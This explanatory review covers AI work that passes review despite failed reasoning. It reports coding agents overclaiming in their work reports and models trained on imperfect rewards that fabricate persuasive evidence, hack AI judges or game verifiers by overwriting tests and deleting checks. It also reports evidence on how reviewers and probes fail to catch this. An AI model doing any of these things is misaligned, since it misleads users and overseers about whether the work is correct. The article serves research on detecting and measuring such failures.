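# Convincing AI work with failed reasoning: how it passes review and how it can be made checkable

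## What it means for AI work to look right when its reasoning failed

AI systems now write reports, legal briefs, analyses and computer programs. Each of these is a work product, meaning something an AI system delivers for someone to rely on. A work product can be wrong and still have polish, which includes fluent prose, tidy formatting, a confident tone and professional vocabulary. One can change any of these without changing the content. The reviewer is the person or AI system that decides whether to accept the work.

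*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real use involving a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. A developer told the agent that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The code looked sound, but when the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent re-examined the setup routine only after it was challenged. It found that the routine discarded every statement it should have run, because it threw out any chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and every chunk began with one.

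The agent had edited the code as it said, and the new code did call the setup routine. But the agent wrongly assumed, without checking, that the tables therefore existed.

### Result, reasoning and report

Polished work makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether the result is right, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the work report describes the work truthfully. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. In the database case the answer to all three questions was no, but the answer to any one can be no while the other two are yes.

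Suppose an AI system totals a supplier's invoices. It adds correctly and reports exactly which files it used, but the supplier mistyped one of the invoices. The total is wrong, although the system's reasoning and report are fine. The standard used to judge a result may also be faulty. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or unphysical.

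In one example from the same study, the answer was correct but the reasoning was wrong. The question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The AI model correctly answered "down", but it argued that the amplitude decreases, which is a different parameter. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

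Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from three frontier models, of which 154 reached the right answer. Among these, 24 contained an error somewhere in the reasoning, but only two had an error in the argument that supported the answer. The other errors were incorrect side claims, numerical slips that made no difference, or mistakes that the model repaired or made while exploring. Two cases are too few for an estimate, though they suggest that right answers with a flawed supporting argument are uncommon on questions of this kind. Harmless-looking errors are much easier to find. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step against a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had used memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key, and sometimes a later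 step corrected the earlier one.

Bad reasoning matters even when the answer is good, because reviewers often cannot check the answer directly and rely on the argument to decide. People also reuse arguments. Somebody who applied the violin argument to an instrument whose amplitude falls while its frequency rises would get the wrong answer. In a few fields a program can check the reasoning, as a proof checker such as Lean does for every step of a formally written proof, but most reports and briefs have no equivalent.

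Yang and colleagues describe a case in which only the agent's report was wrong. The agent created four new to-do files, as it should have, and committed them to the project. But it reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong count had also gone into the project's status file, so the agent had to correct it there as well.

Checking a report of this kind requires a transcript, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, its tool calls and their results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement in a work report that the agent's own transcript contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. The definition does not depend on whether the task succeeded. An agent that delivers correct work may still have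 overclaimed, and stopping halfway is not an overclaim if the agent reports it. Yang and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts claims that go further than the records support, even where nothing in the records contradicts them.

### Neighbouring failures

Hallucination is the most familiar related failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for "plausible yet incorrect statements" that models produce when they guess instead of admitting uncertainty. A reviewer tests a hallucination against the world or a source text, but tests an overclaim against the transcript, which the agent already had. The difference also matters for citations. A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist and is a textbook hallucination, while an unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for.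 Searching for the title will expose a fabricated citation, but someone has to read the source to detect an unsupported one.

Sycophancy means agreeing with a view the user has expressed. It can produce the same false sentence, but the developer with the missing tables had expressed no view and had only reported an error.

Unfaithful visible reasoning is easier to confuse with the present problem. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Researchers usually call it unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what drove the answer. (*GRACE* uses the word differently, for steps that depart from the supplied text.) A model can give a valid argument that isn't how it reached its answer. It can also accurately report a bad inference, as may well have happened with the violin argument. A reviewer checking whether a conclusion holds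 needs the argument to be sound, while faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do next.

The remaining case is deliberate deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked the information and filled the gap with something plausible. It may have had the negative evidence but gone along with what the user seemed to believe, because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief served. The output is identical in all three cases. Before calling an output strategic deception, Shi and colleagues want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected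 the output on that basis. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) looks for a pattern instead of a motive, and distinguishes false output that reliably benefits the system from errors that only happen to benefit it.

The definitions of an overclaim, failed reasoning and a wrong result do not require intent, which is a practical advantage because the evidence is weakest on intent. Ryan Greenblatt coined the term apparent-success-seeking for a model's tendency to make its work look successful at the expense of actual success. His April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models. He doubts that the behaviour reflects coherent goals or intentional sabotage and suspects a jumble of habits that did well in training. When he asked models that had claimed to be finished whether they had followed the full instructions,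 they typically admitted that they had not. Greenblatt leaves open whether the models "knew" this at some level or had just not been prompted to check before.

AI output can mislead people even when developers don't intend it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied misleading output as an unintended effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their ratings, approve of.

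Work can mislead without containing a false statement. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", where each statement is true but the whole misleads. A work report that lists ten genuine edits with check marks, leaving the reader to infer that the job is done, would belong to the last group. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Measured rates of misleading output therefore mostly reflect fabrication, the type that is easiest to check.

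### Why polish used to carry information

Readers could reasonably take careful writing as a sign of careful work, because it took time, and usually less time for people who understood their subject. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. A signal is informative when only those with the underlying quality find it worth the effort, and it stops being informative once everyone can produce it without effort.

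Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, documented this on Freelancer.com, where coders apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job posting. Before language models were widely used, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised a coder's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was worth paying for because it correlated with effort, and effort correlated with completing the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better tailoring correlated with *less* effort. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without this signal, the most able fifth of coders were hired 19%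 less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal when they measured quality by referees' scores at a machine-learning conference.

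This is good evidence that the old rule of thumb no longer holds in that setting, and weaker evidence about why. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts and do not claim to have identified a cause. Researchers with weaker results may rely more on AI tools. The complexity measure counts long sentences and long words, which are only part of polish. The data also end before models that reason at length arrived.

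Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, point out that a draft's roughness also used to give readers some idea of how much work had gone into it, and that uniform polish removes this clue. The errors that remain are harder to see. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) argues that convincing hallucinations are harder to catch than obvious ones, and quotes Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who calls current systems "plausibility engines".

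In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) uses a small economic model to describe how readers rely on an author's reputation when polish no longer helps them judge a paper. Reputation, ρ, is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct paper is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking costs c. On average, trusting a paper yields ρV − (1 − ρ)D, checking it yields ρV − c, and ignoring it yields nothing. Checking is therefore at least as good as ignoring when ρV ≥ c, and at least as good as trusting when (1 − ρ)D ≥ c.

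Suppose relying on a correct paper gains a reader V = 1 and relying on a wrong one loses D = 2. If the burden of checking is 0.3 on the same scale, readers ignore authors with a reputation below 0.30, trust those above 0.85 and check everyone in between. If the burden rises to 0.6, they check only between 0.60 and 0.70. Easier writing increases the burden because more papers compete for the same hours of attention. As the effort of writing falls to zero, the share of papers that anyone checks also goes to zero, and readers rely on reputation alone. This is a theorem about a simplified world in which checking never fails, but Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) that fits it well. When a manuscript named only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it named only the junior co-author. If AI reduces the effort of checking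 faster than the effort of writing, readers check more.

### The false acceptance rate

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work products that a reviewer accepts as right. Wen and colleagues, like many others, call it the false positive rate. A person who relies on accepted work wants to know instead what share of it is wrong, which also depends on how much of the reviewed work was right.

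An example with invented numbers shows how the share of wrong products that a reviewer accepts relates to the share of accepted products that are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 products are right, and the reviewer accepts 95% of those and 30% of the 30 wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 66.5 right products and 9 wrong ones, so 11.9% of the 75.5 accepted products are wrong.

| Right products out of 100 | False acceptance rate | Right products accepted | Wrong products accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
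|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 66.5 | 9 | 11.9% |
| 70 | 50% | 66.5 | 15 | 18.4% |
| 90 | 50% | 85.5 | 5 | 5.5% |

When errors are harder to spot, more of the accepted work is wrong. With the same 70 right products, a rise in the false acceptance rate from 30% to 50% raises the share of accepted products that are wrong from 11.9% to 18.4%. A better model can outweigh that if the improvement is big enough. With 90 right products and a false acceptance rate of 50%, the wrong share is 5.5%, and even if the reviewer accepted every wrong product it would be 10.5%. With 75 right products and a rate of 50%, however, it is 14.9%, which is above the original 11.9%. The break-even point is about 80 right products. Evidence that some kind of training makes errors more convincing is therefore not enough to show that users end up with more of them.

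The calculation treats the quality of the work and the vigilance of the reviewer as independent, but they probably are not. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs time spent checking against time lost to missed errors. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if it slips through. Checking is then worthwhile only while the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks just enough to let errors through in 0.85% of all products, whatever the AI's error rate. If that rate falls from 30% to 10%, the reviewer spends less time checking and the false acceptance rate rises from about 2.8% to 8.5%, so the same number of errors gets through. On this account, improving the AI saves time, but it reduces the number of errors that get through only once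 the error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo reports that it changes under other assumptions. The more robust prediction is that reviewers who overrate a model check less of its work and miss more errors. In a small experiment, Lijo told AI reviewers that the drafting model made errors one-tenth as often as it really did. They checked seven fewer of nine figures than when they were given the true rate. They also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

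*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds another reason to expect the same drift, which is that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. The last few errors of a very accurate system may therefore be the ones most likely to pass. The arithmetic in the table still holds, but nobody should apply a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model to a strong one.

Experimental evidence comes from training models and watching what they learn, giving human and AI reviewers work with errors planted on purpose, and comparing agents' work reports with their transcripts. Evidence from ordinary use comes from recorded chats, coding sessions and code reviews, court records, and published cases in consulting, government and science.

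## Training experiments: when models learn to convince instead of being correct

Developers train most chatbots and coding agents in several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. RLHF usually comes after that and works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
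2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%.
3. The main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

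Developers often reduce the training score by a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this penalty as the standard limit on reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Correctness enters this procedure only through what people happened to notice when they compared the answers.

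### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness, R*, is what developers want. Experts with unlimited time could establish it, but that is too expensive to do at scale. The human rating, R^human, comes from a person with limited time. The training reward, R^train, is a cheap automatic substitute for that rating, such as a reward model, and is the only one that training directly increases.

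Suppose a model can't work out the answer to a question. It writes one wrong answer without support and another with an impressive quotation. The reward model gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.6. Training then makes the second kind of answer more common, although both should score zero for correctness.

People are fooled too only if they share the reward model's weakness, and often they don't. An early summarisation model, trained to maximise word overlap with reference summaries, produced text that anyone could see was barely readable. Training against a reward model that learned from human judgements is more likely to produce text that fools people, because the reward model may have learned their mistakes too.

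### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other from users' comparisons of two models' answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website.

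The programming task used another 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder, and problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people judged programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

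In the main study, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers to 250 questions per task. They saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
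|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators choosing between two options ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain why the rate rose.

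Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three settings (71%, 76% and 90%), so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, but this is weaker evidence because the time limit may have hidden a difference.

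### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked like proper support. When asked how redirecting funds towards open-access journals would affect publishers, the trained model wrongly answered that they would receive more money, and supported this with supposed quotations full of statistics. The statistics were about national economies, not publishers' income, but an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

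The trained model was also better at selecting real fragments of the passage, and it argued for the same option throughout. The original model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, which exposed the faulty reasoning. Its faulty causal arguments were also easier to spot.

The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The evaluator couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when all three passed.

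Obvious slips also became rarer. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue in order. The original model's program referred to earlier customers without checking that there were any, and the evaluator caught this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

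Training made the output better suited to the checks that people were likely to make, which did not always mean more fluent prose or neater formatting. In the programming task, the wrong work passed review partly because it was less readable.

### A control, and a failed detector

To see whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

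The control supports their explanation, but in the reading task its training rewarded the right choice and ignored the argument for it. The arguments were therefore generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. So some of the drop in false acceptance came from the model explaining itself badly, which does little to help someone who needs to rely on its reports. The programming result was more encouraging, because evaluators became both more confident and better calibrated.

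The researchers then tried to detect misleading output with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, even the best version of the probe did little better than chance.

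A deliberately installed trigger may leave a distinctive internal trace that ordinary bad reasoning doesn't necessarily leave. If a model doesn't represent its answer as wrong, there is no knowing deception for a probe to detect.

### How far the result can be trusted

The models were small even by the standards of 2024, and they answered without the long reasoning that is now common. A model that can solve more problems has less need to produce convincing wrong answers, though it may also be better at producing them. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

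The three-minute time limit also matters, because a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. The readers couldn't have read the whole source, so they depended on the argument in front of them. Many real reviewers are in the same position. But the benchmark's own answers came from people working without a time limit, so people could find the errors. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed or compare evaluators of different skill.

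Two easy tests are a very weak check on a program. Rewarding programs for passing a thorough set of tests leaves much less opportunity for this behaviour, as the control run showed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. The code gave the reading model only the first 482 tokens of each story. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored arguments about the story without receiving any of it.

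Under those conditions, the model could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward model by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, giving both models the full story, and having the main model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the full story, while the new model or the new prompts had stopped the decline.

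Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was intentional, because real reviewers also lack the time to check long sources. The original paper doesn't mention the cuts, however, and presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues regard the cuts as bugs that any developer would try to fix. They object to the claim that ordinary RLHF produced an effect of this size, though they don't dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their objection seems right for the reading task, where the result is better understood as showing what happens when neither the model nor its grader can check the answer.

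Chandna and colleagues ran no study with people, so the remaining errors may have become more convincing even as accuracy rose. Suppose the false acceptance rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in the repaired version. Out of 100 answers, a reviewer would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards. If the rate had stayed at 46.7%, the reviewer would accept about 13 of those 28. This calculation combines figures from two experiments, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that the repair could make users better off even if reviewers still became worse at catching errors.

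The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how much these limits affected the result. But wrong programs are accepted mainly because they pass simple tests while failing harder ones, which follows directly from the reward and doesn't depend on the limits.

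No one appears to have replicated the human study on a recent model. The 2024 figures are evidence that the effect can happen, but they are a poor guide to its size in current systems.

### The same pattern with AI judges

Many developers now use an AI model instead of a reward model to judge work that can't be checked automatically. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, using such a judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the official answer, and had to decide whether the final answer was correct.

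Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level. The judges' acceptance of those answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, for instance, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

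Better judges helped a good deal, but the false acceptance rate still nearly tripled with the strongest judge in the family. When each judge's threshold was set so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers, the false acceptance rate for the smaller model's training answers rose from 27% to 86% with the 3-billion-parameter judge and from 16% to 47% with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the strongest of that family.

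One of the answers that fooled the larger judge was to a problem about three children drawing pictures. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures and explained each step clearly, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The answer doesn't resemble a trick aimed at the judge's software, and a hurried person might miss the error too.

As a control, Wang also trained the models with the official answers as the reward. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its lack of improvement under AI judges was due to the judges. The smaller model showed no detectable gain in the same training time, even with the correct reward. These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and no people took part, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for what happens with large models.

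### Training for persuasion

Other experiments reward a model for changing someone's beliefs, regardless of whether what it says is true. They are less like ordinary product development, but they show what a model does when its reward depends only on being convincing.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, which matched the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The gain was only about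 0.6 points for models that developers had already trained heavily.

The most persuasive prompt told models to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only said to be persuasive. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy. People responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and the pressure to supply more of it made it less accurate. This matches the invented statistics in the reading experiment, although political opinions have no answer key and changing one isn't necessarily a mistake.

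*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where fabrication is easier to measure. It draws on records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor, and an AI juror reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

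After training, a 4-billion-parameter model acting as prosecutor shifted an initially sceptical juror's belief by 0.86, up from 0.49. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more outside the courtroom, when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on whether a model used these methods or fabrication.

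Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. For a given set of claims, models became worse at recognising the fabrications as training went on. They did worse still when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor. So at least some of the fabrication wasn't knowing deception.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrications hardly helped. They learned to identify false claims almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest methods as before. Penalising those methods directly worked better. It reduced the number per trial by about 55%, mostly by cutting coercion, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. With the penalty, the shift in belief grew by only about 27% over training. The same AI model played the juror, counted the fabrications and applied the penalties, so a blind spot in that model would affect all three.

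Persuasion learned on one listener can work on others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to persuade a single AI listener also became more persuasive to AI listeners from two other families. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn general weaknesses of reviewers from an automatic reward, although it is not direct evidence about people.

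### Which stage of training is responsible

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to blame sycophancy entirely on RLHF, the training stage usually held responsible. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks to test whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, agrees with the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image.

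After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, which includes RLHF and related methods. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The example answers that models imitate during supervised fine-tuning may therefore matter more than preference training.

Preference training may still be partly responsible for sycophancy, for two reasons. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. Also, much of the material for supervised fine-tuning came from other AI models that had gone through preference training, which could therefore have had an indirect influence. Sycophancy also differs from making a wrong answer convincing to a neutral reviewer. Wen and colleagues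 compared the same model before and after RLHF, so the increase they measured arose at that stage.

Researchers have found different results on which kind of training makes models more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read political arguments from an 8-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with a version trained only on conspiracy texts. Preference training afterwards added 0.03, which wasn't statistically detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from imitating successful conversations, but did find one from selecting replies with a reward model.

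The data probably explain part of the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from arguments the model had already learned to imitate, so it may have had little left to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their reward model tens of thousands of new conversations with measured changes in opinion. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the more persuasive texts were less true.

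### What automatic checks change

Developers now do much of their training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. The training reward for these tasks is much closer to true correctness, because a convincing argument can't raise the reward if the program doesn't read it. Both control experiments suggest that this difference matters.

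However, models can also learn to pass rule-based checks without doing the task as intended. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, these checks are precise in the area they were designed for, but models can exploit loopholes in format, length or test cases. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding models that overwrote tests, deleted checks or ended a program early to get a passing result. It also describes a subtler problem, in which a model's output on a reasoning task satisfies the checker but avoids the reasoning the task was meant to require. For example, a model asked for a general rule that separates two groups of examples might just list which group each example belongs to. Rewarding models for passing results is a plausible source of the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt described.

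Training on checkable tasks also does not necessarily undo what a model learned earlier. Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied three models. In one of them, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final training stage, by 11.7 points, even though that stage used automatically checkable rewards. The other model with such a stage showed only a small rise, so the large increase may be specific to OLMo 3's training recipe.

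A program can confirm that the total in a report matches the invoices, but not that an analyst chose the right comparison or that a precedent supports a legal argument. For work that depends on such judgements, developers have to rely on human ratings, reward models, or AI judges with a rubric (a list of criteria). They can also reward legible solutions or penalise faults in visible reasoning, but then the model has an incentive to make the argument itself please the grader.

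A grader that is right most of the time can still have weaknesses that a model learns to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an AI grader without a fixed, rule-based check was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, but it accepted 15.1% of responses that contained no final answer. Such errors matter more in training than in a one-off review, because a model may produce thousands of responses, and each faulty one the grader accepts makes similar responses more likely.

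## Experiments on reviewers: what polish does to error detection

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training changed the content of the models' answers as well as their presentation, so polish alone may not explain the rise in false acceptance. To isolate polish, researchers would plant flaws in one piece of work, make versions that differ only in wording, formatting and tone, assign reviewers to the versions at random, and count the flaws each group finds. Random assignment avoids a problem with records of ordinary use, such as the chats behind Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, where people who ask an AI for polished documents may differ from others in how carefully they check things.

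A good experiment would also count objections to parts that are fine, because a reviewer who objects to everything finds every flaw. It would confirm that polishing left the flaws equally visible, since an AI that tidies a draft can hide a gap under new text or accidentally fill it. None of the trials below does all of this.

### One proposal in three versions

Atlassian, a workplace software company, came closest. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed the answers of 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each of them reviewed a colleague's proposal to reduce the number of IT support tickets by building a self-help website. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of tickets.

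Reviewers received one of three versions at random: a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft with an "Early Draft" label. Atlassian describes AI polish as fixing grammar, adding formatting and swapping plain words for business language.

Readers of the unlabelled polished draft were 22% less likely than readers of the rough draft to flag the missing adoption plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, so some may have noticed a flaw but not reported it because the document looked finished. They were 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised and 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort.

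Atlassian doesn't publish the detection rates behind these percentages, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If 50% of the readers of the rough draft caught the missing plan, a 22% relative drop would leave 39%. With about 300 people per version, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 20% caught it, the same relative drop would leave 15.6%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Atlassian calls the effect significant but doesn't report a statistical test. It also used an AI model to code the reviewers' written answers, and doesn't mention having a person check the coding.

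The reading times complicate the company's explanation that readers take polish as a sign they can be less careful. Less careful readers should skim, but readers of the polished draft spent 62% more time on it and read 31% more slowly. If the 31% is a drop in words per minute, the polished draft was about 12% longer, so the versions differed in more than surface polish. The polished draft may have been harder to follow, leaving readers with less attention for what was missing.

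Some independent support comes from a task force at the journal *Organization Science*, which Newport quotes in *Easy is Overrated*. The task force found that submissions' scores on a standard measure of reading ease fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. It blames AI writing for longer words, more complex sentences and more jargon.

The labelled version partly tests the two explanations. It carried the line "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Atlassian reports that these additions almost entirely removed the effect of polish, although it gives no figure for how well readers detected the flaws. Readers were as willing to criticise the labelled version as the rough draft, and the share who considered it highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. They still rated the author's effort highly.

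A label doesn't make a text easier to read, so if it restored detection, readers of the unlabelled version had mostly read less carefully or withheld criticism. But a request for feedback might lead people to report more flaws in any document, rough or polished. To tell these possibilities apart, Atlassian would have needed a fourth group that received the rough draft with the same label and request.

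### Editing abstracts by people and by AI

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured how much people changed a text rather than which flaws they found. They took 45 published computer-science papers and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. Then 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts. They randomized whether each editor worked on the original human abstracts or the AI ones, and whether the editor knew which.

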